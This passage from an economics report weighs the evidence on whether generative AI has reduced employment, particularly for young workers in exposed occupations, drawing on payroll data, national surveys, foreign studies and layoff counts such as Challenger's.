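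Graduates in general may have had a bad few years, which is the explanation Brynjolfsson and colleagues find hardest to rule out. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, some of whom studied while schools and universities were closed. The table covers firms with records back to 2018. It shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

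| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, percentage points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for degrees halves the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect along with the effect of other causes, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach and may replace graduates for that reason. It is equally possible that the adjustment removes only the effect of other causes. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few similar jobs to compare with the more exposed ones.

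In occupations with many graduates, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed occupations. This gives little support to the view that AI caused the fall, and something besides exposure seems to matter in these professions. In occupations with few graduates, young people clearly fared worse in the more exposed ones, and the gap extends to people aged up to 30. The problem in exposed clerical and service jobs therefore can't be limited to graduates.

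A weak job market for everyone starting out could be part of the explanation. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which firms keep the staff they have and rarely add more. New entrants suffer first because they depend on vacancies. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* adds that employment rates have grown more slowly for young adults at every level of education than for other workers. Many young people without degrees work in jobs that AI hardly affects, so AI isn't the only problem young people have. But a weak market for all new entrants doesn't explain why young people in exposed occupations have done worse than others their age.

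### Remote work

Some economists think remote work has hurt beginners, because it is harder to train someone through a screen. Many jobs that people can do from home are also highly exposed to AI. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work.

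Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll records and got the opposite result: the link with AI became stronger and the link with remote work shrank. They also found a gap among jobs that people can rarely do from home, where the more exposed include bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks. Remote work can hardly explain the gap in those jobs. The question is still open for programmers and analysts, because two large datasets disagree and nobody has shown which is more accurate.

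### How far the payroll sample resembles the country

ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average US firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. In the ADP sample, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, it fell two points behind, with a plausible range from six points behind to one point ahead.

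The two sources agree closely about professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment rising by 13% in the most exposed occupations and falling by 12% in the least exposed. Part of the difference between the sources may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses, since the survey's overall gap roughly doubles, to about five points, without the weights.

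The gap looks real in the industries most people associate with office work, but it may be far smaller across the whole economy. Some young people whom banks and software firms no longer hire could be doing exposed jobs in hospitals, schools and government offices, or at firms too new or too small to appear in the sample. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 19% to every young office worker in the country.

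### Résumés and job advertisements

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by the Harvard economists Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, compares firms instead of occupations. It uses résumés and vacancies covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and counts a firm as having adopted AI if it advertised for an "AI integrator", someone to build AI into its work. According to a summary by the website AI World, junior hiring at firms that had adopted AI slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment continued to grow. The slowdown was strongest among people with mid-tier educational backgrounds.

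This supports the payroll study with different data and a direct sign that a firm is using AI. But firms that recruit AI specialists may differ from others in many ways, including how much they over-hired in 2021. The objection about the timing of the early payroll figures also applies to a slowdown at the start of 2023.

In Britain, Klein Teeselink (2025) used LinkedIn profiles and likewise found declines in exposed entry-level employment. A contributor to what appears to be the same study describes its method in a comment beneath Iscenko and Curto Millet's article. The study adds a third comparison to the usual two, between more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, and finds less hiring in the more exposed ones. The contributor argues that this rules out interest rates as the cause, because they affect firms and not individual workers. That argument goes too far, because a firm that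 can no longer borrow cheaply may cut new software projects before payroll administration, and those cuts would fall mainly on exposed jobs.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, whom Iscenko and Curto Millet cite, also found falling employment among early-career workers in Denmark, but their comparison of workplaces suggested that AI was not the cause.

### France and Canada

*Generative AI* (2026), a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations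 and notes that jobs people can do remotely are also easier to automate.

Bergeaud and colleagues found no clear difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. This is consistent with the fall in hiring because contract terminations have fallen too. A firm that used to hire ten people a year and lose ten might now hire seven and lose seven. Its headcount stays the same, but three fewer young people get a permanent job there each year. The American records also show less hiring and fewer departures.

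In Canada, the evidence against AI as the main cause is stronger. A Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little evidence that AI caused the fall. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), another study from the agency, lists other possible causes, including adjustment after the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States.

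Canada's weak youth job market also affects teenagers, whom office automation would hardly touch because few of them work as programmers or analysts. The Canadian research centre CSLS (2026) attributes at least 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring, and finds that the teenage employment rate is at its lowest in five decades, excluding the pandemic. AI could still be making things worse for some workers. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are having more and more trouble finding work.

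Even if hiring fell everywhere, AI could still have had an effect, because hiring could have fallen further in exposed jobs. In the invented town, young people's employment could drop by 40 in exposed occupations and by 10 in the others, a difference of 30. But when hiring falls everywhere, a headline about youth hiring in general, in Canada or anywhere else, is poor evidence about AI.

### What would settle whether AI is the cause

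The most useful evidence would come from firms that got AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, as in Raymond and Dillon's study. ADP's records can't provide that evidence, because the firms are anonymous and Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't check which of them use AI. Researchers would need to repeat Raymond and Dillon's study with agents that can carry out whole tasks, and in occupations besides programming. They would also need national records of every job, with workers' ages and occupations, to see where rejected applicants went.

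Comparing states gives only rough evidence of whether AI is responsible. In the states where people use Claude most, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 19%, and the fall is smallest in the states that use it least. This pattern is what we would expect if AI were responsible, but a slump in technology and finance could also produce it, because states with heavy AI use probably have more jobs in those industries.

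A recovery in hiring would help show why young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. If they catch up once firms hire freely again, the low-hire economy was probably the main cause. If hiring recovers for nurses and electricians but not for junior analysts, AI becomes a much more likely cause, especially if the firms that use it most hire the fewest juniors.

An employment gap among people aged 26 to 30 would not necessarily show that AI is replacing people who already have jobs. Someone who failed to get a first office job at 23 in 2023 turned 26 in 2026, so a fall in entry-level hiring can later reduce the number of experienced workers in older age groups.

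## Total employment, and how much the null results rule out

Employers could sharply cut hiring of young people in exposed occupations without much effect on total employment. The national job figures are the obvious place to look for a wider effect, but they were confusing in late 2026. In November, US employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), and the Labor Department took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall in unemployment to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year.

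Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. That seems inconsistent with the pay data, since hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, and employers competing for scarce workers usually have to pay more. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, treats a fall of 6,000 as ordinary monthly noise and doubts that the labour force is really shrinking yet. The share of people of prime working age with a job was unchanged at 80.7%.

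The data on productivity and pay are no clearer. Output per hour outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which revised the figure up slightly from the first estimate in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average since 1947. Workers received 52.7% of output in pay and benefits, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

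None of these figures can show whether AI has displaced workers, because each has to be compared with what it would have been without AI. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), which copies the official data, gives 6.9 million unemployed people. At an unemployment rate of 4.0%, that implies a labour force of about 171 million, with 164 million employed. If AI had put 850,000 people out of work, the rate would have been 3.5% without it, but the 4.0% figure alone would not show this.

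The other totals have the same weakness. A firm can raise its output per hour by replacing three clerks with software, or by keeping the clerks and selling more. Labour's share of income falls when firms automate, but also when a chipmaker charges more for each chip, even if nobody has lost a job to software. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation was already outpacing the creation of new tasks decades before ChatGPT.

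### Denmark

Researchers get closer to an answer by comparing people or firms that use AI with others that don't. The most detailed such comparison produced a null result, meaning an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, lawyers, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Their latest survey, from late 2024, covered 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. They worked with Statistics Denmark to link the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation. They then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release, up to December 2024.

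The estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were all close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had the same changes in employment, hiring and departures as those that didn't, including among early-career workers. Denmark is a reasonable place to look for such effects, because its employers can hire and dismiss people about as cheaply as American ones.

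The work did change. Users saved about 3% of their time on average, and 85% spent the saved time on other tasks in the same job. At workplaces with an official chatbot policy or programme, 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to change the average.

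In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard said they could rule out effects larger than 1%. The 2026 version is more cautious. About 40% of workers in the comparison workplaces had used chatbots at work even though their employers did nothing to promote them, so the study compares more AI use with less. If every Danish accountancy firm hired fewer trainees because it expected AI to do their work, hiring would fall equally at firms that did and didn't promote chatbots, and the estimate would still be zero. The records also stop before agents that can finish a whole programming task came into wide use.

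### The Yale Budget Lab

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, tracks the occupational mix of the whole US labour market, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were eliminating office jobs on a large scale, the shares of the occupations most exposed to it should be shrinking unusually fast. The lab's first report covered the 33 months from ChatGPT's release to August 2025. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers' own summary, published by Brookings, describes a broadly stable labour market.

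In its 14 October 2026 update, the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and changes in the occupational mix had not clearly followed the arrival of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Changes in the occupational mix would not show some kinds of displacement. If AI reduced demand for labour by 2% in every occupation, each occupation's share of employment would stay the same. An occupation can also keep its share for years while employers stop hiring beginners. A large loss can also look small on this measure, because one percentage point of US employment is 1.6 million people.

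### Confidence intervals and power

Whether a null result is reassuring depends on its margin of error. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculate how much displacement is still consistent with several null results. For one of these, they repeated a Budget Lab comparison of occupations more and less exposed to AI, using the government's monthly household survey. They estimate that employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 1.3% relative to the others between early 2022 and early 2026.

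The 95% confidence interval around that estimate runs from a relative fall of 4.9% to a relative rise of 7.9%. If researchers drew many new samples and calculated an interval from each in the same way, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true figure. A loss of 4%, a gain of 4% and no change are therefore all compatible with the data.

Meng and Chen report the interval in logarithms, as −0.050 to 0.076. At the lower end, e^−0.050 = 0.951, so employment would be 4.9% lower than it would have been without AI. If the more exposed occupations now employ 50 million people, a little under a third of everyone in work, they would have employed 50 ÷ 0.951 = 52.6 million without AI, so 2.6 million jobs would be missing. At the upper end, e^0.076 = 1.079 and 50 ÷ 1.079 = 46.3 million, so AI would have added 3.7 million jobs. A finding of "no clear effect" is therefore consistent with anything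 from a loss of 2.6 million jobs to a gain of 3.7 million.

Some of the 2.6 million might not be a net loss to the economy, because this comparison, like the payroll study of young workers, can count people twice if they take less exposed jobs instead.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With an interval this wide, the chance of detecting a true loss of 5% is only about one in three, and for a 2% loss about one in ten. Researchers usually aim for a chance of four in five, which here would require a loss of nearly 9%. Surveying more people would reduce only part of the uncertainty, because much of it comes from differences between occupations, which grow and shrink for many reasons besides AI, and the number of occupations is limited.

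### How large a loss could one expect by now?

A study that can't detect a 5% fall in employment is still useful if AI could plausibly have caused a 20% fall, but not if it could have caused at most a 2% fall. Meng and Chen therefore compare each interval with a benchmark they call full conversion, in which all the time workers save with AI turns into lower employment.

The estimates of time saved come from surveys of American workers. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. Over the period of the Budget Lab comparison, they reported saving about 36 hours for every 100 hours they spent using AI.

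Meng and Chen had no reliable figures for AI hours in each occupation, so they assumed that these are proportional to Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. In their formula,

change in log employment = −q × D × u,

u is an occupation's observed exposure, D converts it into the share of work time spent with AI, and q is the employment lost per unit of that time. For the Budget Lab comparison, D is 0.46. The permit clerk with an observed exposure of 17.5% would spend about 8% of the week working with AI. Under full conversion q is 0.36, so councils would employ nearly 3% fewer clerks.

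They then found the largest q that each confidence interval allows. For the Budget Lab comparison it is 0.39, which is above 0.36, so the data can't exclude full conversion. They did the same for a comparison designed by Bharat Chandar, one of the researchers behind the payroll study, and for official estimates of employment in 686 occupations. The table gives the results in terms of employment. For the first two comparisons, the losses under full conversion are approximate and calculated from Meng and Chen's figures.

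| Comparison | Period | Estimated change in exposed occupations | Largest loss the interval allows | Loss under full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design, household survey | Early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3% | 4.9% | About 4.5% |
| Chandar's design, household survey | Late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6% | 4.8% | About 3.7% |
| 686 occupations, official estimates (per standard deviation of exposure) | May 2022 to May 2025 | −0.7% | 2.2% | 1.2–1.4% |

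They conclude that neither household-survey result rules out the possibility that employment has fallen by an hour for every hour AI saved. The third result doesn't rule it out either, and its standard error would have to fall by more than half before it could.

The Budget Lab comparison comes close to ruling out full conversion. Meng and Chen at first found that one variant, which adjusts for the trend from 2015 to 2019, did rule it out, but that result came from 499 simulated samples and disappeared when they used nearly two million. The main comparison would reach the threshold for ruling it out if AI hours rose with exposure about 10% more steeply than they assumed.

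The survey data suggest an error in the other direction. Across 22 broad occupational groups, AI hours rise only about a quarter as steeply with exposure as the calculation assumes. If the same is true of individual occupations, which it may not be, people in less exposed occupations use AI almost as much as people in more exposed ones, and comparing the two groups shows very little about how AI affects jobs.

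Without an adjustment for broad occupational group, the 686-occupation comparison did find a clear loss, with employment growing 2.7% less for each standard deviation of exposure. But the same calculation for 2016 to 2019 gave 1.6% less, so much of the pattern may be older than ChatGPT. Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they chose their methods after seeing the relevant results, which makes any result just short of statistical significance harder to interpret.

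The true loss could be larger than the full-conversion benchmark, which counts only the time that workers say they save. The benchmark leaves out chatbots that answer customers with no employee involved, and managers who stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do next year.

Still, the null results rule out the most dramatic accounts of job losses so far. A 10% fall in employment in exposed occupations lies well outside both household-survey intervals, provided the two groups would otherwise have grown alike. The time savings also suggest smaller losses. Even if workers saved 2.2% of all hours and employers cut jobs to match, the country would lose about 3.6 million jobs, whereas 10% unemployment would mean about 10 million more unemployed people than in November 2026.

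### The Danish result excludes more

The Danish study is more informative about young workers, although Meng and Chen can't put it on quite the same scale. They assume that encouragement raised the share of staff using chatbots by 35 percentage points and that each additional user saved about 3% of working time. Under these assumptions, encouragement would have saved about 1% of all hours at those workplaces.

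Early-career workers made up about 8% of staff there, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than 0.33 points in that share. If older workers kept all their jobs, a fall of that size would mean a loss of 0.36% of all jobs, equivalent to roughly a third of the time saved. So in this comparison, most of the saved time did not turn into lost jobs for early-career workers. But the study could still have missed the loss of about one early-career job in 22, which would matter a good deal to people looking for a first job.

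### Why unemployment is a poor detector

Anthropic's March 2026 study found no clear rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but by its own rough estimate it could have missed a rise smaller than about one percentage point. In a more precise version of the analysis, Meng and Chen estimate that unemployment in exposed occupations rose by 0.2 points relative to other occupations, with an interval from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.58.

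That limit is looser than it sounds, because a small rise in unemployment could accompany a much larger fall in employment. Meng and Chen assume that one person becomes unemployed for every four jobs lost, and that 45% of the unemployed find work or stop looking each month. If employers cut the same number of jobs every month for three years, most of the people who became unemployed early on would have left the count long before the end. Averaged over the period, the figures would include fewer than three unemployed people for every 100 jobs lost so far.

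### Slow spread and no effect

Esposito and Zhang (2026) think payroll totals can't yet show whether AI is slowly reducing work or having no effect. Their paper, *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, separates what happens inside existing businesses from what new products and firms add. Existing businesses can use AI to cut labour almost at once, but a new business may start with a founder working alone and hire its first employee years later, so payroll statistics record the losses before the gains. Both economists work at micro1, which recruits people to help train AI models.

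Their historical example is the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new US firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of nearly a million a year. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42% of payroll workers. Part of the gap between new and existing firms is bookkeeping, because a firm can't have a net loss of jobs in the year it first hires anyone. The evidence that automation caused the pattern is also mixed. In industries more exposed to automation, existing firms had clearly lost ground by 1982, but by 1998 the estimates for both old and new firms were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

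Esposito and Zhang then simulate an economy in which AI becomes 50% more efficient and starting new projects gets cheaper. Existing businesses need time to find customers for the extra output they can now produce.

| How the efficiency gain arrives | Deepest fall in paid hours | Hours back to normal after |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.6% | About 3 years |
| Gradually, over about seven years | 0.23% | About 7 years |

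A sudden fall of 4.6% would have been obvious in the payroll data, and none occurred. A gradual fall of 0.23% would be much harder to see, because it amounts to about 380,000 of the 164 million jobs in the United States, spread over almost four years. In November 2026, the Labor Department revised its job figures for the previous two months by 78,000.

Esposito and Zhang also checked employment in 72 industries from the end of 2022 to early 2026. For each standard deviation of exposure to language models, total employment grew by 0.85 percentage points less, with a standard error of 0.98. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8 points less to 1.1 points more, so this null result is also compatible with a wide range of effects. They rightly conclude that their gradual scenario and no effect at all would look the same at this stage.

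They argue that the two should differ in where a difference appears first. They expect it within occupations and in the hiring of new entrants to exposed jobs, before it reaches industry totals. The 19% gap among workers aged 22 to 25 fits this expectation. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, fits it too, finding that initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13% among the new graduates most exposed to AI.

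This is weaker support than it seems. Esposito and Zhang wrote their paper after researchers had reported the gap among young workers, so they were not predicting something unknown. Their model has no age groups or occupations, so the expectation about new entrants, though sensible, doesn't come from the simulation. An ordinary hiring slump also hits new entrants first. In Denmark, up to the end of 2024, new entrants did no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than elsewhere.

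Payroll figures can also make displacement look worse than it is. The number of US businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Most businesses without employees are part-time, and nobody knows how many exist because of AI. But if some displaced office workers now work for themselves, a payroll survey reflects the loss of their old jobs and omits their new work.

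### Two ways to misread a null

Yale found no link between AI and employment, but the intervals don't rule out that AI is costing some people their jobs. They are especially uninformative about small groups. If young people hold 8% of exposed jobs, as early-career workers do in the Danish workplaces, and a tenth of the jobs held by young people disappear, total employment in exposed occupations falls by 0.8%. Neither household-survey comparison could reliably detect a loss of that size, even though those young people would find it much harder to start a career.

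How much a null result rules out also depends on its date. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect on new graduates to be detectable. Their null result for summer 2026 therefore carries more weight than similar findings from 2023 or 2024, when fewer people used AI and the tools could do less.

The Budget Lab interval extends further towards gains than towards losses, so it is no better evidence of hidden job losses than of hidden job creation. It is therefore also a mistake to assume that the losses are real and the data haven't caught up. The claim that losses haven't shown up yet can explain away any null result, unless the person making it also says how large the losses should be and by when they should appear.

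Humlum and Vestergaard compare their findings to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains from computers arrived about a decade later. But this is a risky precedent. People remember Solow's remark partly because the gains arrived, and nobody quotes similar remarks about technologies that never had much effect.

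Slow adoption can't explain the whole Danish result either. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff to use them, 93% of workers had used one and 28% used one every day. Employers there might still need years to reorganise around the tools, but they had already adopted them. In Esposito and Zhang's simulation, the more slowly the gain arrives, the smaller the loss, which offers little support for the idea that slow adoption is delaying a large loss. But their result depends on a single 50% improvement, and AI has kept improving.

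More use of AI will make the delay argument easier to test. If workers saved twice as much time as they do now and employers cut employment by the full amount, employment in exposed occupations would fall about 9% behind employment in the others. A comparison as precise as today's would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting that gap. Reported savings would double in a little over two years if they kept growing at the rate seen between late 2024 and mid-2026. If the estimated gap were still close to zero then, delay would be a poor explanation, and it would be much more likely that employers were using most of the saved time for other work.

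## Layoffs that employers blame on AI

National employment figures don't show why jobs were lost, but employers sometimes give a reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs, keeps the best-known count of layoffs blamed on AI. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that US employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the job cuts they announced in November 2026, or 28%. From January to November, they blamed it for 142,393, or 21%. Since 2023, when Challenger began tracking AI as a reason, they have blamed it for 214,218, or roughly 6% of all announced cuts.

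### How Challenger counts

Challenger collects the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives, without verifying it. The count includes planned cuts as well as dismissals, and CME Group warns that the count doesn't distinguish between cuts due soon and cuts due years later.

| Period | Announced cuts | Blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
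| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Total announced cuts fell by 41% between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while the number blamed on AI rose by 160%. Much of the fall in the total came from government. Government bodies announced 295,273 cuts in the first eight months of 2025, when the federal workforce was shrinking, but 22,229 in the same months of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026). Excluding government cuts, the total fell by between a fifth and a quarter between the two eleven-month periods, and the share blamed on AI still rose from about 6% to 21%.

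Some of that rise may be a change in wording. A company that would have called its layoffs a restructuring in 2025 may have called them an AI reorganisation in 2026. Employers blamed restructuring for about 11,700 cuts a month in the first eleven months of 2025 and about 9,200 a month in the first eight months of 2026, while cuts blamed on AI rose from about 5,000 a month to 12,900. Even if the whole fall in restructuring cuts came from relabelling, it would explain only about a third of the rise in AI cuts. But employers also blamed fewer cuts on the economy, and they may have relabelled some of those too.

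The monthly figures vary widely because a few large announcements dominate them. The 97% fall between May and October doesn't mean that AI became less able to replace people. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) announced that it would cut between 20% and 30% of its product supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI, according to Human Resources Director. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies that month and 15,790 in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters. P&G's plan probably accounts for most of both figures. If Challenger attributed the plan to AI, as seems likely, it also makes up much of the month's AI total. But the cuts are spread over four years, and many aren't to office jobs, because product supply includes factories and distribution.

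Challenger also has to decide which job cuts to count under AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for July gives two examples. Visa announced a 7% reduction and said AI would reshape its work, so Challenger filed those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, adopted new software and eliminated 12 nursing positions in utilisation review, which checks whether care is necessary. The nurses' union said AI was replacing the nurses, while hospital leaders called that "misleading". Challenger filed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". That category had 20,219 cuts in 2025, and adding them to the 54,836 listed under AI in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* would raise the year's AI total by more than a third.

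### Goldman Sachs's count and ordinary layoffs

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a similar count by economists at Goldman Sachs, who found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Challenger's total to the end of October was about 193,000. For October alone, Goldman counted about 1,200 and Challenger 1,265. The closeness of the counts suggests that both groups collect announcements competently, but it doesn't make the attribution to AI more reliable, because both rely on the reasons companies give.

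Neither count includes jobs that disappear because a company stops hiring or doesn't replace people who leave. In June 2026, Goldman used a model of employment in the industries AI affects most to estimate AI's wider effect, a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month. Its closeness to Challenger's 2026 count of 12,900 a month is a coincidence, because Challenger counts announced cuts without subtracting new jobs, while Goldman estimates a net change that includes jobs never filled.

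Both figures are small compared with ordinary turnover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about actual layoffs, usually counts 1.5 to 2 million US layoffs and discharges a month. The cuts blamed on AI in November 2026 would be a little over 1% of that, even if they had all taken effect that month. All the cuts blamed on AI that Challenger has counted since 2023 amount to about one job in 770.

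Announcements are also a poor guide to how many people are losing their jobs. In the first ten months of 2025, planned layoffs rose by 65% from a year earlier, but actual layoffs remained mostly low, at least until mid-September, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. Announced cuts jumped by 71% in November 2026, while new weekly claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). The news covers large employers' announcements, but most layoffs happen at firms whose plans go unreported.

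### What an employer may mean by blaming AI

An employer that blames AI for layoffs may mean that software already does the work, that managers expect it to soon, or that the company needs the money for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April 2026 that even where AI hasn't replaced the jobs, the money for them is going to AI. If a software company dismisses 500 people to pay for computer chips, it hasn't automated their tasks. This isn't displacement in the usual sense, though those people have still lost their jobs.

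AI washing is blaming AI for job cuts that were made for other reasons. Often the claim is partly true. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees hired too many people during the pandemic and needs only 800. AI then allows it to manage with 700, so it dismisses 300 people, 100 of them because of AI. Challenger records 300 AI cuts if the company blames AI and none if it blames restructuring. Correcting the count would require knowing how many people the company would have dismissed without AI, which even its managers may not know.

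Layoffs are especially hard to attribute in a recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Goldman economist Joseph Briggs's finding that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns. A company might install software in a good year, keep the staff, and dismiss them when sales fall two years later. It could then truthfully blame either the software or the economy.

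### Block

In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, the head of Block, announced that the payments company would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. In a letter to shareholders, he wrote that the business was strong and that AI tools allowed much smaller teams to do the work. Block's shares rose more than 20% in after-hours trading.

Block had grown during the pandemic from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to more than 12,000 three years later. After the cut, it was still about 50% larger than in 2019. Dorsey conceded that Block had over-hired but said it had corrected this by mid-2024. When Block cut more than 900 jobs in March 2025, he told staff the aim was not to replace people with AI. Coding agents improved a lot over the next eleven months, so he could have been sincere both times.

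The rise in Block's share price doesn't show that investors believed the explanation. A company that stops paying 4,000 salaries becomes more profitable whatever the reason, at least until the work suffers. Block also reported strong quarterly results and raised its profit forecast on the same day. Its shares had lost about four-fifths of their value since 2021, so Dorsey had a good reason to cut costs with or without AI.

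AI probably affected how many jobs Block cut. But the company had more than tripled its staff in three years, so it very likely would have had jobs to cut even without AI. Challenger's method can't show how many of the 4,000 cuts were due to AI and how many to the earlier hiring.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, said in February 2024 that its new AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company had also stopped hiring for most roles, and its own staff shrank from about 5,000 to 3,800 in a year, mainly because it didn't replace people who left.

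Klarna already needed to save money before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Investors had valued it at $45.6 billion in 2021 but only $6.7 billion a year later, and it cut a tenth of its staff in May 2022. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to present itself as an AI company.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that the quality of service had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The recruitment began as a small pilot, and Klarna kept the AI assistant, which it said was doing the work of 853 agents by that November. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that the AI failed, as many commentators claimed. Klarna was not publicly traded at the time of the original announcement or the reversal. Its shares rose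 by about 15% on their first day of trading in September 2025.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a clearer mistake. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were in fact increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them. The bank employs nearly 50,000 people, so the cut was too small for investors' reactions to be inferred from its share price. The mistake became public because the union had members answering the phones. Without them, outsiders could not easily have checked the bank's claim, and a count like Challenger's would have recorded 45 jobs lost to AI.

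A company that blames layoffs on AI is more believable when the explanation embarrasses it. Chegg, which sells homework help to students, cut 45% of its staff in October 2025 and blamed AI, along with a fall in visitors from Google. Its customers could get answers from chatbots for free, and its shares had lost about 99% of their value since 2021. Chegg had nothing to gain from telling investors that AI was ruining its business. AI displaced these workers by drawing away Chegg's customers, rather than by automating the workers' jobs.

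### Reasons to overstate AI's part, or to hide it

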